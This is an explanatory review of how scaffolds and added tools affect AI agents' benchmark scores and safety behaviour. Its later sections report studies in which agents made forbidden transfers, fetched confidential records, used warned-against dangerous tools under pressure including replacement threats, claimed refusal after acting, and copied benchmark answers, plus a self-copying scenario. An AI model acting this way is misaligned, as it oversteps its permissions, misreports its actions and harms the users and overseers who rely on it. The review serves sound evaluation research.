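A search tool gives an agent facts it could not otherwise reach, but a file editor adds almost nothing new for an agent with a shell, which can already edit files. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested this second kind of change on a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro with 642 tasks. Three open-weight models ran in mini-SWE-agent, which has a single bash shell and stops any command after 30 seconds, and in Pi and OpenCode, which add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit.

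| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The extra tools made almost no difference to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, although neither had much room to improve. GLM-5.3 could have gained at most 4.4 points. Even on 51 especially hard tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 43 with the shell alone and 44 in each of the other scaffolds. Inkling's scores varied more, but the largest gap was between Pi and OpenCode, which both have the extra file tools, so no one could have predicted it from a list of tools.

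Token use changed more than the score. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in Pi. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three scaffolds, so the saving depended on the model. A developer who plans to add file tools may need to forecast token costs more than the success rate.

Dan and colleagues found that the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether runs succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the opposite in an experiment with three models, three scaffolds and 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Moving from their minimal scaffold to their fullest one raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved them by 2.5 to 5 points.

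The two experiments changed different things. Zhang and colleagues' better scaffolds retried failed calls, checked the agent's work and managed its memory, within a 50-step limit. They deliberately picked models of similar strength, so differences between models account for little of the variation. Dan and colleagues mostly changed the file tools, and set a 50-minute deadline but no step limit. A forecaster who reads that "the scaffold matters" should check whether the scaffold gave the agent new tools or new chances to recover from mistakes.

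METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) supports the finding of small effects with a different measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model's success rate falls to a set level. When it resampled its results to account for chance, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a simple loop called ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance alone would give. GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%. Codex has the more sophisticated file editor, but Triframe has the model propose several actions at each step and carries out the best-rated one. METR notes that people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively. In these unattended tests, GPT-5 sometimes finished by offering further help, although no user was present.

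The number of tools is a poor guide to performance for the same reason. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) counts 43 tools in Claude Code and one in mini-SWE-agent. Yet on Scale Labs' current leaderboard for the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.40% of the tasks in Claude Code, and Gemini 4 Argon solves 99.22% in mini-SWE-agent. The models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, but it shows that a strong model can do nearly all of this work through a shell.

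Network access gives an agent with a shell new resources, which can include existing fixes, as in Cursor's tests. While preparing the benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. About a third of the successes had depended on finding the answer, so a forecast for a change in network access should state whether copied fixes count as successes.

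### How gains change as models improve

A tool should add less to a stronger model if that model can already do the step the tool helps with. CAIS's figures for SWE-bench Pro fit this. Moving from Terminus-2's bare command line to Codex raised GPT-5.4's score by 4.2 points, from 50.5% to 54.7%. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini gained 12.4 points, GPT-5.4 nano gained 14.7, and the older GPT-5 gained about 25.

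*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) studied the trend directly. It tested five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, which adds planning and context management as well as file tools. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 percentage points (18 tasks) with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 points (8 tasks) with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. On its own, that drop could be due to chance.

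Public results for SWE-bench Verified, which Hu and colleagues also analysed, show a larger fall. The OpenHands scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet. The stronger model had fewer failures left to fix, which explains only part of the difference. OpenHands removed 29% of the failures Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in mini-SWE-agent, but only 16% of Claude 4 Sonnet's.

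The DeepSeek models showed a different pattern. OpenCode hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, the weakest of them, helped the intermediate models considerably, and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without. Hu and colleagues suggest that models below some threshold of capability can't reliably use a complex scaffold. DeepSeek-R1 made about 8 tool calls per task in OpenCode and DeepSeek-V3.2 made about 101, which is consistent with this explanation.

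When a task is a chain of steps, the gain from a tool rises and falls in the same way as models get stronger. Suppose a tool raises the success rate on the last of four steps to 90% for every model. A weak model that completes each of the other steps 40% of the time, and the last one 5% of the time unaided, gains 5 percentage points on the whole task, because it usually fails at an earlier step. A middling model with rates of 80% and 30% gains 31 points. A strong model with rates of 95% and 85% gains only 4, because it already completes the last step most of the time.

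A model's position on this curve depends on the task. Hu and colleagues also used ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program from scratch, often tens of thousands of lines long, to match the behaviour of an existing one. On this benchmark, only the newest models benefited consistently from OpenCode, which is the opposite of what one would expect if gains shrank as models improved. Across all 200 tasks, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent and 51.7 in OpenCode, a gain of 8.8 points, compared with its gain of 2.67 on bug repair.

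On the same benchmark, Hu and colleagues added parts of a complex scaffold to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Four tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.57 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 3.54. This is the closest these coding studies come to testing the same model with only its tools changed, but the models also switched to built-in tool calling, which can change results by itself. Task-specific subagents, which the main agent could call to study the original program or test the copy, raised the scores by 5.91 and 4.46 points. Compressing the agent's history cut the tokens it read by more than half but lowered the scores by 4.86 and 3.85 points, because the agent lost details it needed later.

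File tools that duplicate what a shell can already do made little difference when strong models repaired bugs, but a clear difference when they wrote whole programs. A statistical forecast that adds a fixed number of points for each scaffold would not capture this unless it also let the effect vary with the model and the task.

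## Forecasting success rates for an untried pairing of model and tools

Forecasters can use item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to compare test-takers, to estimate how a model will do in a scaffold it has never run in. They can do this if public results include the model in other scaffolds and the scaffold with other models. The method can add a fixed amount for each scaffold and still predict gains of different sizes for different models and tasks.

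### Abilities and difficulties on one scale

The simplest form of the theory, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker *i* an ability *θ<sub>i</sub>* and each question *j* a difficulty *β<sub>j</sub>*. The probability of a correct answer is

*P* = σ(*θ<sub>i</sub>* − *β<sub>j</sub>*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>).

The function σ turns any number *x* into a probability *P*. A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if ability exceeds difficulty by 1, and 27% if it falls short by 1. The number *x* is called the log-odds because it is the natural logarithm of the odds, *P*/(1 − *P*).

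Nobody observes abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer searches for the values that best explain the recorded passes and failures. A question that few test-takers pass gets a high difficulty. Among people who answer the same questions, the ability estimate depends only on how many they get right. When people answer different questions, the estimate also allows for how hard those questions were. Only the differences between abilities and difficulties matter, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

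When the exam is a benchmark, the test-takers are agents. The ordinary method needs some of an agent's own results before it can estimate that agent's ability, which rules out a forecast for an untried pairing. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, get around this by splitting an agent's ability into a part for the model *m* and a part for the scaffold *s*:

*P* = σ(*θ<sub>m</sub>* + *θ<sub>s</sub>* − *β<sub>j</sub>*).

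Suppose a model has ability 0.5 and a task has difficulty 1. In a scaffold with ability −0.5, the log-odds of success are 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −1, so the agent has a 27% chance of success. In a scaffold with ability 0.8, the log-odds are 0.3 and the chance is 57%. The same change of scaffold raises the chance from 88% to 96% on an easy task of difficulty −2, and from 2% to 6% on a hard task of difficulty 4. The better scaffold adds 1.3 to the log-odds in each case, but the gain in percentage points is largest for tasks of medium difficulty, much as it was when we treated a task as a chain of steps.

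With the formula, a forecaster can use one model's results to help forecast another's. Suppose model B solves 27% of equally hard tasks in scaffold X and 57% in scaffold Y, while model A solves 50% in X and has never run in Y. Model B's log-odds of success are 1.3 higher in Y than in X. Model A's log-odds in X are 0, so the forecast for A in Y is σ(1.3), or 79%. To forecast a score on a whole benchmark, the forecaster calculates the probability of success on each task and averages the probabilities.

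### How well the formula predicts held-out pairings

Ge and colleagues tested this on public results from SWE-bench Verified and from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They hid every result for some pairings of model and scaffold, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the hidden passes and failures. They scored the predictions by the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect forecasts.

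| Basis of the forecast | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate among other agents | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Standard item response theory, fitted to all results including the hidden ones | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The baseline forecast in the first row uses only the difficulty of each task, so it is the same for every agent. Adding the two abilities closes at least four-fifths of the gap between the baseline and a fit that used the answers.

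This score depends only on the order of the forecasts. If a forecaster subtracted 2 from all the log-odds, every forecast success rate would fall but the score would stay the same. The table therefore doesn't show that agents with a forecast of 57% succeed 57% of the time. Another experiment by Ge and colleagues gives more information about the accuracy of the rates themselves. For 30 held-out pairings on SWE-bench Verified, the forecast ability differed from the ability estimated from the full results by 0.79 on average. For a task that an agent solves half the time, an error of that size would produce a forecast of 31% or 69%.

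The method also requires that the model and the scaffold each appeared in the earlier results, though not together. The formula treats a scaffold only as a label. If a developer adds a shell to an in-house scaffold, the modified scaffold gets a new label with no ability estimate. The formula doesn't account for the fact that the rest of the code is the same or that other scaffolds contain a shell.

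Ge and colleagues forecast results on tasks that no agent had attempted by predicting each task's difficulty from its description, tests and reference solution. These forecasts scored between 0.763 and 0.841 on four benchmarks, compared with 0.656 to 0.732 for a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate. Nobody has yet forecast results for untried scaffolds from descriptions of their tools, which Ge and colleagues leave to future work.

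### Does a scaffold help every model equally?

Adding the two abilities assumes that a scaffold shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount. Ge and colleagues compared the sum with other ways of combining the abilities, but the scores were too close to establish which assumption is right. The sum scored 0.939 on held-out results, as did a version that let each model have its own sensitivity to scaffolds. Taking the larger of the two abilities scored 0.937, even though that rule implies that a better scaffold often makes no difference.

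*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides a more direct test by running every model in every scaffold on the same questions. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting data, and used 53 questions from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and GPT-5.5. Starace planned three attempts at each question in each pairing, for a total of 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished.

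The first scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the model breaks down the task, carries out the parts and reviews progress, taking a different role for each. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out in a fresh prompt.

A software error spoiled many of the Claude runs. Starace analysed the data twice, once counting these runs as failures and once excluding them. The results below exclude them.

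| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one model's best and worst scaffolds differ by 10 points or more on Level 1 | Supported: Haiku's differed by 25 points |
| The strongest models show smaller gaps between scaffolds than mid-tier models | Rejected: Opus had the largest gap of all, on Level 2 |
| Planner-Actor-Rater beats ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1 | Partly supported: it clearly helped the three Claude models on Level 2, but not Gemini or GPT-5.5, and it also helped Sonnet on Level 1 |
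| Planner-then-executor has a particular advantage on questions that involve reading files | Rejected: none of the ten combinations of model and level supported it |

The fourth result is based on only 16 questions with document attachments. Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 questions among them correctly with ReAct, so planning could not have improved their scores on those.

The second hypothesis held on Level 1, where the gap between scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus answered 84% of those questions correctly with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct. A forecaster extrapolating from Level 1 would have expected the choice of scaffold to hardly matter for Opus on Level 2.

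To test whether the scaffolds helped every model equally, Starace fitted a regression similar to Ge and colleagues' formula. It predicts the log-odds of success from the model, the scaffold, the level and the difficulty of the individual question. Starace then let the effect of each scaffold differ between models, which improved the fit far more than chance would explain (*p* < 0.0001), whether or not the data included the spoiled runs. Compared with ReAct, the two structured scaffolds added 1.20 and 1.29 to Opus's log-odds of success, and most of the other models gained significantly less.

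The study's comparison of scaffolds is flawed because they did not have the same tools. All three had a shell and Python, but ReAct also had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. The 28-point gap therefore reflects a change of tools as well as a change of control loop. Web search also used each provider's own search service where one was available, so Anthropic's search may partly explain why the Claude models gained more.

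Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor shared a set of tools, so unequal tools can't explain why their effects differed between models. On Level 1, Haiku scored 22.6% with planner-then-executor, clearly below its score with Planner-Actor-Rater, whereas GPT-5.5 scored about the same with both (84.9% and 84.3%).

The software error makes the size of the Opus gap uncertain. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code for a web page that the software could not read, which mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two structured scaffolds on Level 2. The Opus gap is 28 points if the spoiled runs are left out and 14 if they count as failures. Leaving them out assumes that they would otherwise have gone as well as the rest, but questions that depend on a page that won't load may be harder than average. The true gap is probably between the two figures.

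Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, although the registered plan was to leave it on. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may partly replace that reasoning. If so, the gaps would be smaller with reasoning on, which is how people normally use these models.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where changing the scaffold moved two models' success rates in opposite directions. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 fell from 57.1% in OpenHands to 30.2% in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra rose from 49.2% to 60.3%. A forecaster who knew every score except GPT-6 Astra's in Pi could have assumed that the switch would change its log-odds of success as much as Claude's, which gives a forecast of 24%. Using the average change across the four other models in the experiment gives 44%. The baseline forecast of no change, 49%,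 is closer to the actual result than either.

The transcripts suggest one reason for the difference. Pi's shell has no default time limit, so a command that never finishes can stall the whole run. GPT-6 Astra, however, set its own limits on most shell calls. A forecaster could not have learned from scores on other scaffolds how much that habit would matter in Pi.

### Forecasting the order of agents and the level of their scores

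One can extend the formula to allow for how well a particular model suits a particular scaffold:

log-odds = *θ<sub>m</sub>* + *θ<sub>s</sub>* + *γ<sub>ms</sub>* − *β<sub>j</sub>*.

For an untried pairing, past scores contain no direct evidence about *γ<sub>ms</sub>*, so the forecaster has to set it to zero. How much this matters depends on how widely *γ* varies compared with the models' abilities. Let *V<sub>M</sub>* be the variance of the abilities and *V<sub>MS</sub>* the variance of *γ*. With many tasks, the agreement between model rankings in two randomly chosen scaffolds is

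*V<sub>M</sub>* / (*V<sub>M</sub>* + *V<sub>MS</sub>*).

This is 1 if every scaffold suits every model equally well, and 0.5 if fit varies as much as ability does. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, call it inter-scaffold reliability and estimate it for the nine benchmarks on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard, allowing for the limited number of tasks. Their estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. They are imprecise because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval is 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard. Still, the ranking of models in one scaffold evidently predicts their ranking in another much better on some benchmarks than on others.

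Collecting more results in the same scaffolds doesn't solve this. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153. Extra tasks make the estimates of the same few *γ* values more precise but give no information about the value for a new scaffold.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion from largely the same data. It reports that rankings stay stable when the scaffold is new, while predictions of absolute scores get worse. The study aimed to save money by running new agents on only part of a benchmark, ideally the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, and predicting their full scores from the results. The table shows how this worked for different groups of held-out agents, using the task-selection method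 that performed best on each benchmark.

| Agents held out | Rank correlation | *R*<sup>2</sup> for scores |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| All agents using one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.90 | 0.54 |

An *R*<sup>2</sup> of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. On Online-Mind2Web, *R*<sup>2</sup> was below zero for new scaffolds even though the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. This can happen if, for example, the forecasts for three agents are 70%, 60% and 50%, and their actual scores are 45%, 35% and 25%. The order is perfect, but every forecast is 25 points too high.

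However, the new agents had already run on some of the tasks, so their results reflected how well each model suited the new scaffold. Ndzomga therefore shows that agents' ranking on part of a benchmark predicts their ranking on all of it. Hardy and colleagues address the harder problem of using the ranking on an old scaffold to predict the ranking on one that nobody has run. The table also doesn't show that new scaffolds make scores hard to predict, because *R*<sup>2</sup> was even lower when Ndzomga held out agents at random.

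The two studies do agree that rankings are easier to predict than scores. Hardy and colleagues also found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on all the benchmarks. Even so, reversals between similar models are likely and mean very little. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another, and came last in a third. The test had only 15 tasks, and rerunning Sonnet in an identical set-up moved its score from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks.

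Forecasts of future progress show how much an agent's success rate depends on its scaffold. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast in February 2025 the benchmark scores that the best agents would reach by January 2026. They first fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and then used an S-shaped curve to convert the rating into a benchmark score.

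The low-elicitation forecast used results from 17 models in one simple scaffold with a shell, Python and a file editor. The high-elicitation forecast added the best publicly reported results, which typically came from scaffolds with more tools or other affordances, more computation, or prompts written for the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 |
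|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold makes a difference of 33 points for models released at the same time, and it moves the forecast date for reaching 90% from January 2028 to March 2026. By comparison, the method's typical error was 9.5 points when Pimpale and colleagues tested it on past results, although those results came from six question-answering benchmarks, not from agents. The gap on Cybench is smaller, probably because developers had put little effort into scaffolds for it, so a forecast for high elicitation depends partly on how much effort developers will make.

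Their high forecast of 87% implies that the benefit of better scaffolds would grow, even when measured in log-odds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, a difference of 1.2 in log-odds. Adding 1.2 to the log-odds of their low forecast, 54%, gives only 80%.

A model's scores are easier to predict when the forecaster doesn't need to know the effect of a particular scaffold. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of them, and predicted the hidden scores from the rest with a median error of 4.6 points. But the published scores come from tests that may differ in their prompts, reasoning effort and evaluation software, so the method predicts roughly what someone would report for a model, not what the model will score with a specified set of tools.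 Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the evaluation software alone can move a score by more than 5 points.

### Scaffolds that nobody has seen

The closest evidence for a completely new scaffold comes from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a system that uses classifiers trained on earlier agents' runs to predict from the first part of a new run whether it will succeed. When a classifier is confident enough, the system stops the run and records the predicted result. This does not count as a forecast in a prediction evaluation, because the agent has already started using its new tools.

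On Terminal-Bench, Shi and colleagues removed from the training data either every run with the new agent's model or every run with its scaffold. At the same confidence threshold of 0.85, 81.8% of the runs that the system stopped as successes were successes when the model was new, compared with 69.0% when the scaffold was new. The system saved 35.4% of steps with a new model and 17.7% with a new scaffold. They suggest that a scaffold sets the pattern of a run, including when the agent acts and what feedback it sees, so signs of success learned from other scaffolds can mislead the system.

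Predictions of failure held up better. When the scaffold was new, 91.8% of them were correct, compared with 88.0% when the model was new, but the system was confident enough to make them in only 11.2% of runs, compared with 26.8% for a new model. Using only these predictions, it kept the ranking of 37 agents almost intact, with a correlation of 0.994. The correlation is this high partly because most runs continued to the end and contributed their actual results.

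Past scores are therefore most useful to a developer whose new tools come in a scaffold that other models have already used. In that case, Ge and colleagues' method gives a starting estimate of ability that is about as accurate as running the new pairing on ten randomly chosen tasks. It is better for ranking agents than for predicting a particular success rate. If the developer has built a new scaffold around the shell, the method gives no estimate, so the developer has to run some tasks or predict what the agent will do with a shell from its known strengths and habits.

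## How added tools change what an agent chooses to do

Past scores help forecast how often an agent will fix a bug, but not how often it will delete the contents of a directory that is blocking its task. An easy way to forecast such choices is to describe the situation to the model and ask what it would do. This works only if the model's answers without tools match what it does when it has them.

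### Answers and actions

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue against assuming that a model's answers about hypothetical situations match its behaviour as an agent. The tests they criticise give a model a short description of such a situation, usually with a few actions to choose from, and treat its choices as evidence of how safe or ethical it is. Applying the results to an agent requires assuming that the bare model's answers generalise to the same model in a scaffold. They object that the two differ in their inputs, outputs, interaction with the world and internal processing.

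Suppose a model is about to be replaced. The information it receives would differ between a questionnaire and a task it carries out as an agent. A questionnaire would state that the replacement happens tomorrow, point out that the model could copy itself, and ask whether it would. An agent would have to work out the same facts from an email about an upgrade, mixed in with lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a list of files, and nobody would point out that it had a moral choice to make. The outputs differ too. The questionnaire offers two or three ready-made options, while the agent builds its own course of action from many tool calls, each of which may look harmless.

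An agent sees the results of its actions and adapts to them over many steps, whereas a questionnaire usually ends after one answer. The scaffold also changes how the model processes a problem by prompting it to plan and storing information for later.

Some of the evidence for these differences concerns ability more than choice. One scaffold raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%, but that doesn't show that a questionnaire would misjudge how the model behaves. The evidence on wording is more relevant. Models often answer differently when a question changes in form but not in meaning, and if they give different answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer is a wrong prediction. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried them out as agents. They suggest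 that this happens because developers mostly use short text exchanges to train models to behave well. They call their evidence preliminary and the question open.

Their argument shows that a questionnaire needs checking against behaviour, but it can still be useful. Suppose that models which choose a harmful option in 5% of answers take it in 15% of runs as agents, and that models which choose it in 10% of answers take it in 30% of runs. The answers would understate the rate of harmful actions, but a forecaster could correct for this by multiplying by three. To find such a relationship, someone has to collect answers and actions from the same models.

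When a developer adds a tool to an agent, the agent's earlier runs are a better starting point for forecasting its behavior than a questionnaire. In those runs, the agent was already reading real files and taking many steps in the same scaffold. The tool adds a new action, a description for the agent to read, and new results. However, the earlier runs contain no examples of the agent taking that action.

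### When a tool makes a violation possible

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, directly compared models' answers with their actions. They simulated a bank that allowed transfers of up to $1,000 and forbade customers from splitting a payment to get around the limit. They wrote 250 requests of five kinds and gave each one to Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B under three conditions, for 1,500 runs in total. In the text condition, the model could only write a reply. In the other two, it had tools for making transfers and keeping a log. The software let forbidden transfers through in one of these conditions and blocked them in the other.

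The table shows how often each model broke the rules. In the text condition, a violation means advice that broke the policy. With tools, it means a forbidden transfer that the model attempted or completed. Each figure for the tool condition combines the runs with and without blocking.

| Kind of request | Llama, text | Llama, tools | Mistral, text | Mistral, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | none reported | 0% |
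| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | none reported | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claim of administrative authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

A forecaster who had seen only Llama's text replies would have expected no violations and been wrong by 12 to 85 percentage points. The result for Mistral is less clear. Both models complied perfectly in text according to the paper's abstract, but Mistral gave advice that broke the policy in 18% of its replies to two kinds of request. In emergencies, it broke the rules equally often with and without tools.

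The comparison also overstates what the tools changed. The model could not make a forbidden transfer in the text condition, so part of the increase comes from counting bad transfers instead of bad advice. A model may also refuse more readily when it cannot do what the user asks. A fairer control would have the model write out the call it would make, or give it a transfer tool that does nothing. Rodríguez and colleagues found that showing a model the tools can be enough to make it refuse far fewer harmful requests. Yu and colleagues also tested only one task, on two models that were already old in 2026.

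A much larger study seems to contradict them. Gringras gave six leading models from early 2026 questions that test for social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and badly judged refusals. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses collected. Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when answering directly, 75.1% in a ReAct loop with tools, and 75.0% when a second copy of the model criticised a draft. Both differences were within the 2-percentage-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent.

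The remaining scaffold lowered the rate to 68.6%. It split each question into parts and sent them to the model in separate calls, usually without the multiple-choice options. When Gringras put the options back, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none, so much of the apparent harm came from a change in the question. In a further experiment, every call included the whole question. The models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 to multiple-choice questions both with and without the scaffold. On open-ended versions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without.

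These results don't rule out a large effect of tools on rule-breaking, because Gringras's tools couldn't do any harm. The ReAct loop had a calculator, a scratchpad and a search function that looked only through the prompt, and the models called one of them in about a quarter of the runs with available records. A model can write a biased or sycophantic answer with or without a calculator, so *a* in *r* = *a* × *p* × *c* stayed at 1 throughout. Yu and colleagues' transfer tool raised *a* from 0 to 1 by making a forbidden payment possible. A forecaster should therefore expect a scaffold that only adds reasoning steps to affect conduct much less, on average, than a tool that makes a new violation possible.

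The two studies also used different models, and newer ones might simply behave better. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) provides some evidence against this explanation. It tested GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, whose rates of safe answers had changed by only −0.8 and +1.0 points with the ReAct loop in Gringras's study. With tools that could fetch confidential records, and no special safety instructions, GPT-5.2 made at least one forbidden call in 69% of runs and DeepSeek in 79%. Most of the requests used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training, and there was no condition without tools, so these rates don't measure the effect of adding a tool. They do show that a model can misuse consequential tools even when a scaffold barely changes how safe its written answers are.

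### Refusing in words while calling the tool

Cartagena and Teixeira mainly wanted to know whether a model's words match its tool calls within the same run. They simulated work in six fields, including medicine, finance and law, with tools that returned invented records containing personal details. A program checked every call against a list of forbidden actions. Each request came with one of three system prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use the available tools to help, the safety prompt added a warning to check that each action was authorised, and the encouraging prompt told the model to call tools proactively. The table shows the share of runs with at least one forbidden call.

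| Model | Neutral | Safety | Encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% |

Even with the safety prompt, in 219 runs a model made a forbidden call and then refused the request in its final message. The mismatch was greatest for GPT-5.2 with the encouraging prompt. It refused in 266 runs, and in 211 of those (79%) it had made a forbidden call. For Claude the figure was 7%. A forecaster who took a refusal to mean that no forbidden call had been made would have done reasonably well with Claude but very badly with GPT-5.2.

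Some of these refusals may contradict the models' actions less than they seem to. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the message that followed all the tool calls, so a model could have fetched some records, noticed that they were confidential and declined to pass them on. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads data counted as forbidden, so an agent that read a record to check whether it could be shared would have failed the test. Reading a record without permission is still a violation, but it is less serious than disclosing it, and forecasters should predict the two separately.

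Models can also state a rule correctly and then break it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave 12 models tasks that they could in principle complete with either a permitted tool or a dangerous one. The instructions named the dangerous tool, explained what harm it would cause and warned against using it. When asked whether they were allowed to use it, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases on average. Under pressure, they still used it in 46.9% of scenarios on average, from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

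The question in that test was about permission, so the answers show that the models could identify the rule but don't show whether they would predict following it. The result does rule out using a quiz on the rules to predict whether an agent will obey them.

The dangerous tool's name also had a large effect. Sehwag and colleagues replaced harmful-sounding names with harmless-sounding ones while keeping each tool's function and the warning about its consequences. The rate for o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, and the average across models from 46.9% to 64.2%. A developer who wants a forecast of how an agent will use a new tool should therefore give the forecaster the exact name the agent will see.

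### One opportunity or many

PropensityBench pressured agents with up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about matters such as deadlines, financial losses or plans to replace the agent. The agent had up to 12 turns to respond to the initial task and to each message, and a run counted as a violation if it used the dangerous tool at any point. The average violation rate rose from 18.6% before any pressure to 46.9% by the end, but some of the increase could come from the extra opportunities to use the tool, because the first figure covers only the initial task and the second covers all 13 stages.

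Two models illustrate how much this matters. Before any pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 used the dangerous tool in 3.6% of scenarios and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 3.7%. If the chance were 3.7% at every stage, independently of what had happened before, the chance of at least one use over 13 stages would be

1 − (1 − 0.037)<sup>13</sup> ≈ 39%.

Gemini reached 77.8%, about twice as much, so pressure probably made it more likely to break the rule. Claude reached only 12.2%. Either it became less likely to use the tool as the run went on, or its violations were concentrated in a few scenarios where it was always likely to fail. The two models looked the same in the initial evaluation but differed by more than 65 points in the longer one.

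A forecast of an agent's behavior should specify the length of the run. "The agent will misuse the payment tool in 4% of cases" could refer to each request, each hour of work or each complete task, and the rates for these can differ by a factor of ten. Giving an agent a shell often lengthens its runs, because it can now test its work and try again, and a longer run gives it more chances to do something it shouldn't.

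### Attempted and completed actions

An agent attempts an action when it makes the tool call, and completes it when the call takes effect. If the software blocks a forbidden payment, the agent has still attempted it. The attempt rate estimates the propensity *p* in the formula, while the completion rate also depends on the agent's competence and on whether the software lets the call through. A forecaster who sees only completed actions could mistake an agent that is repeatedly blocked for one that never tries.

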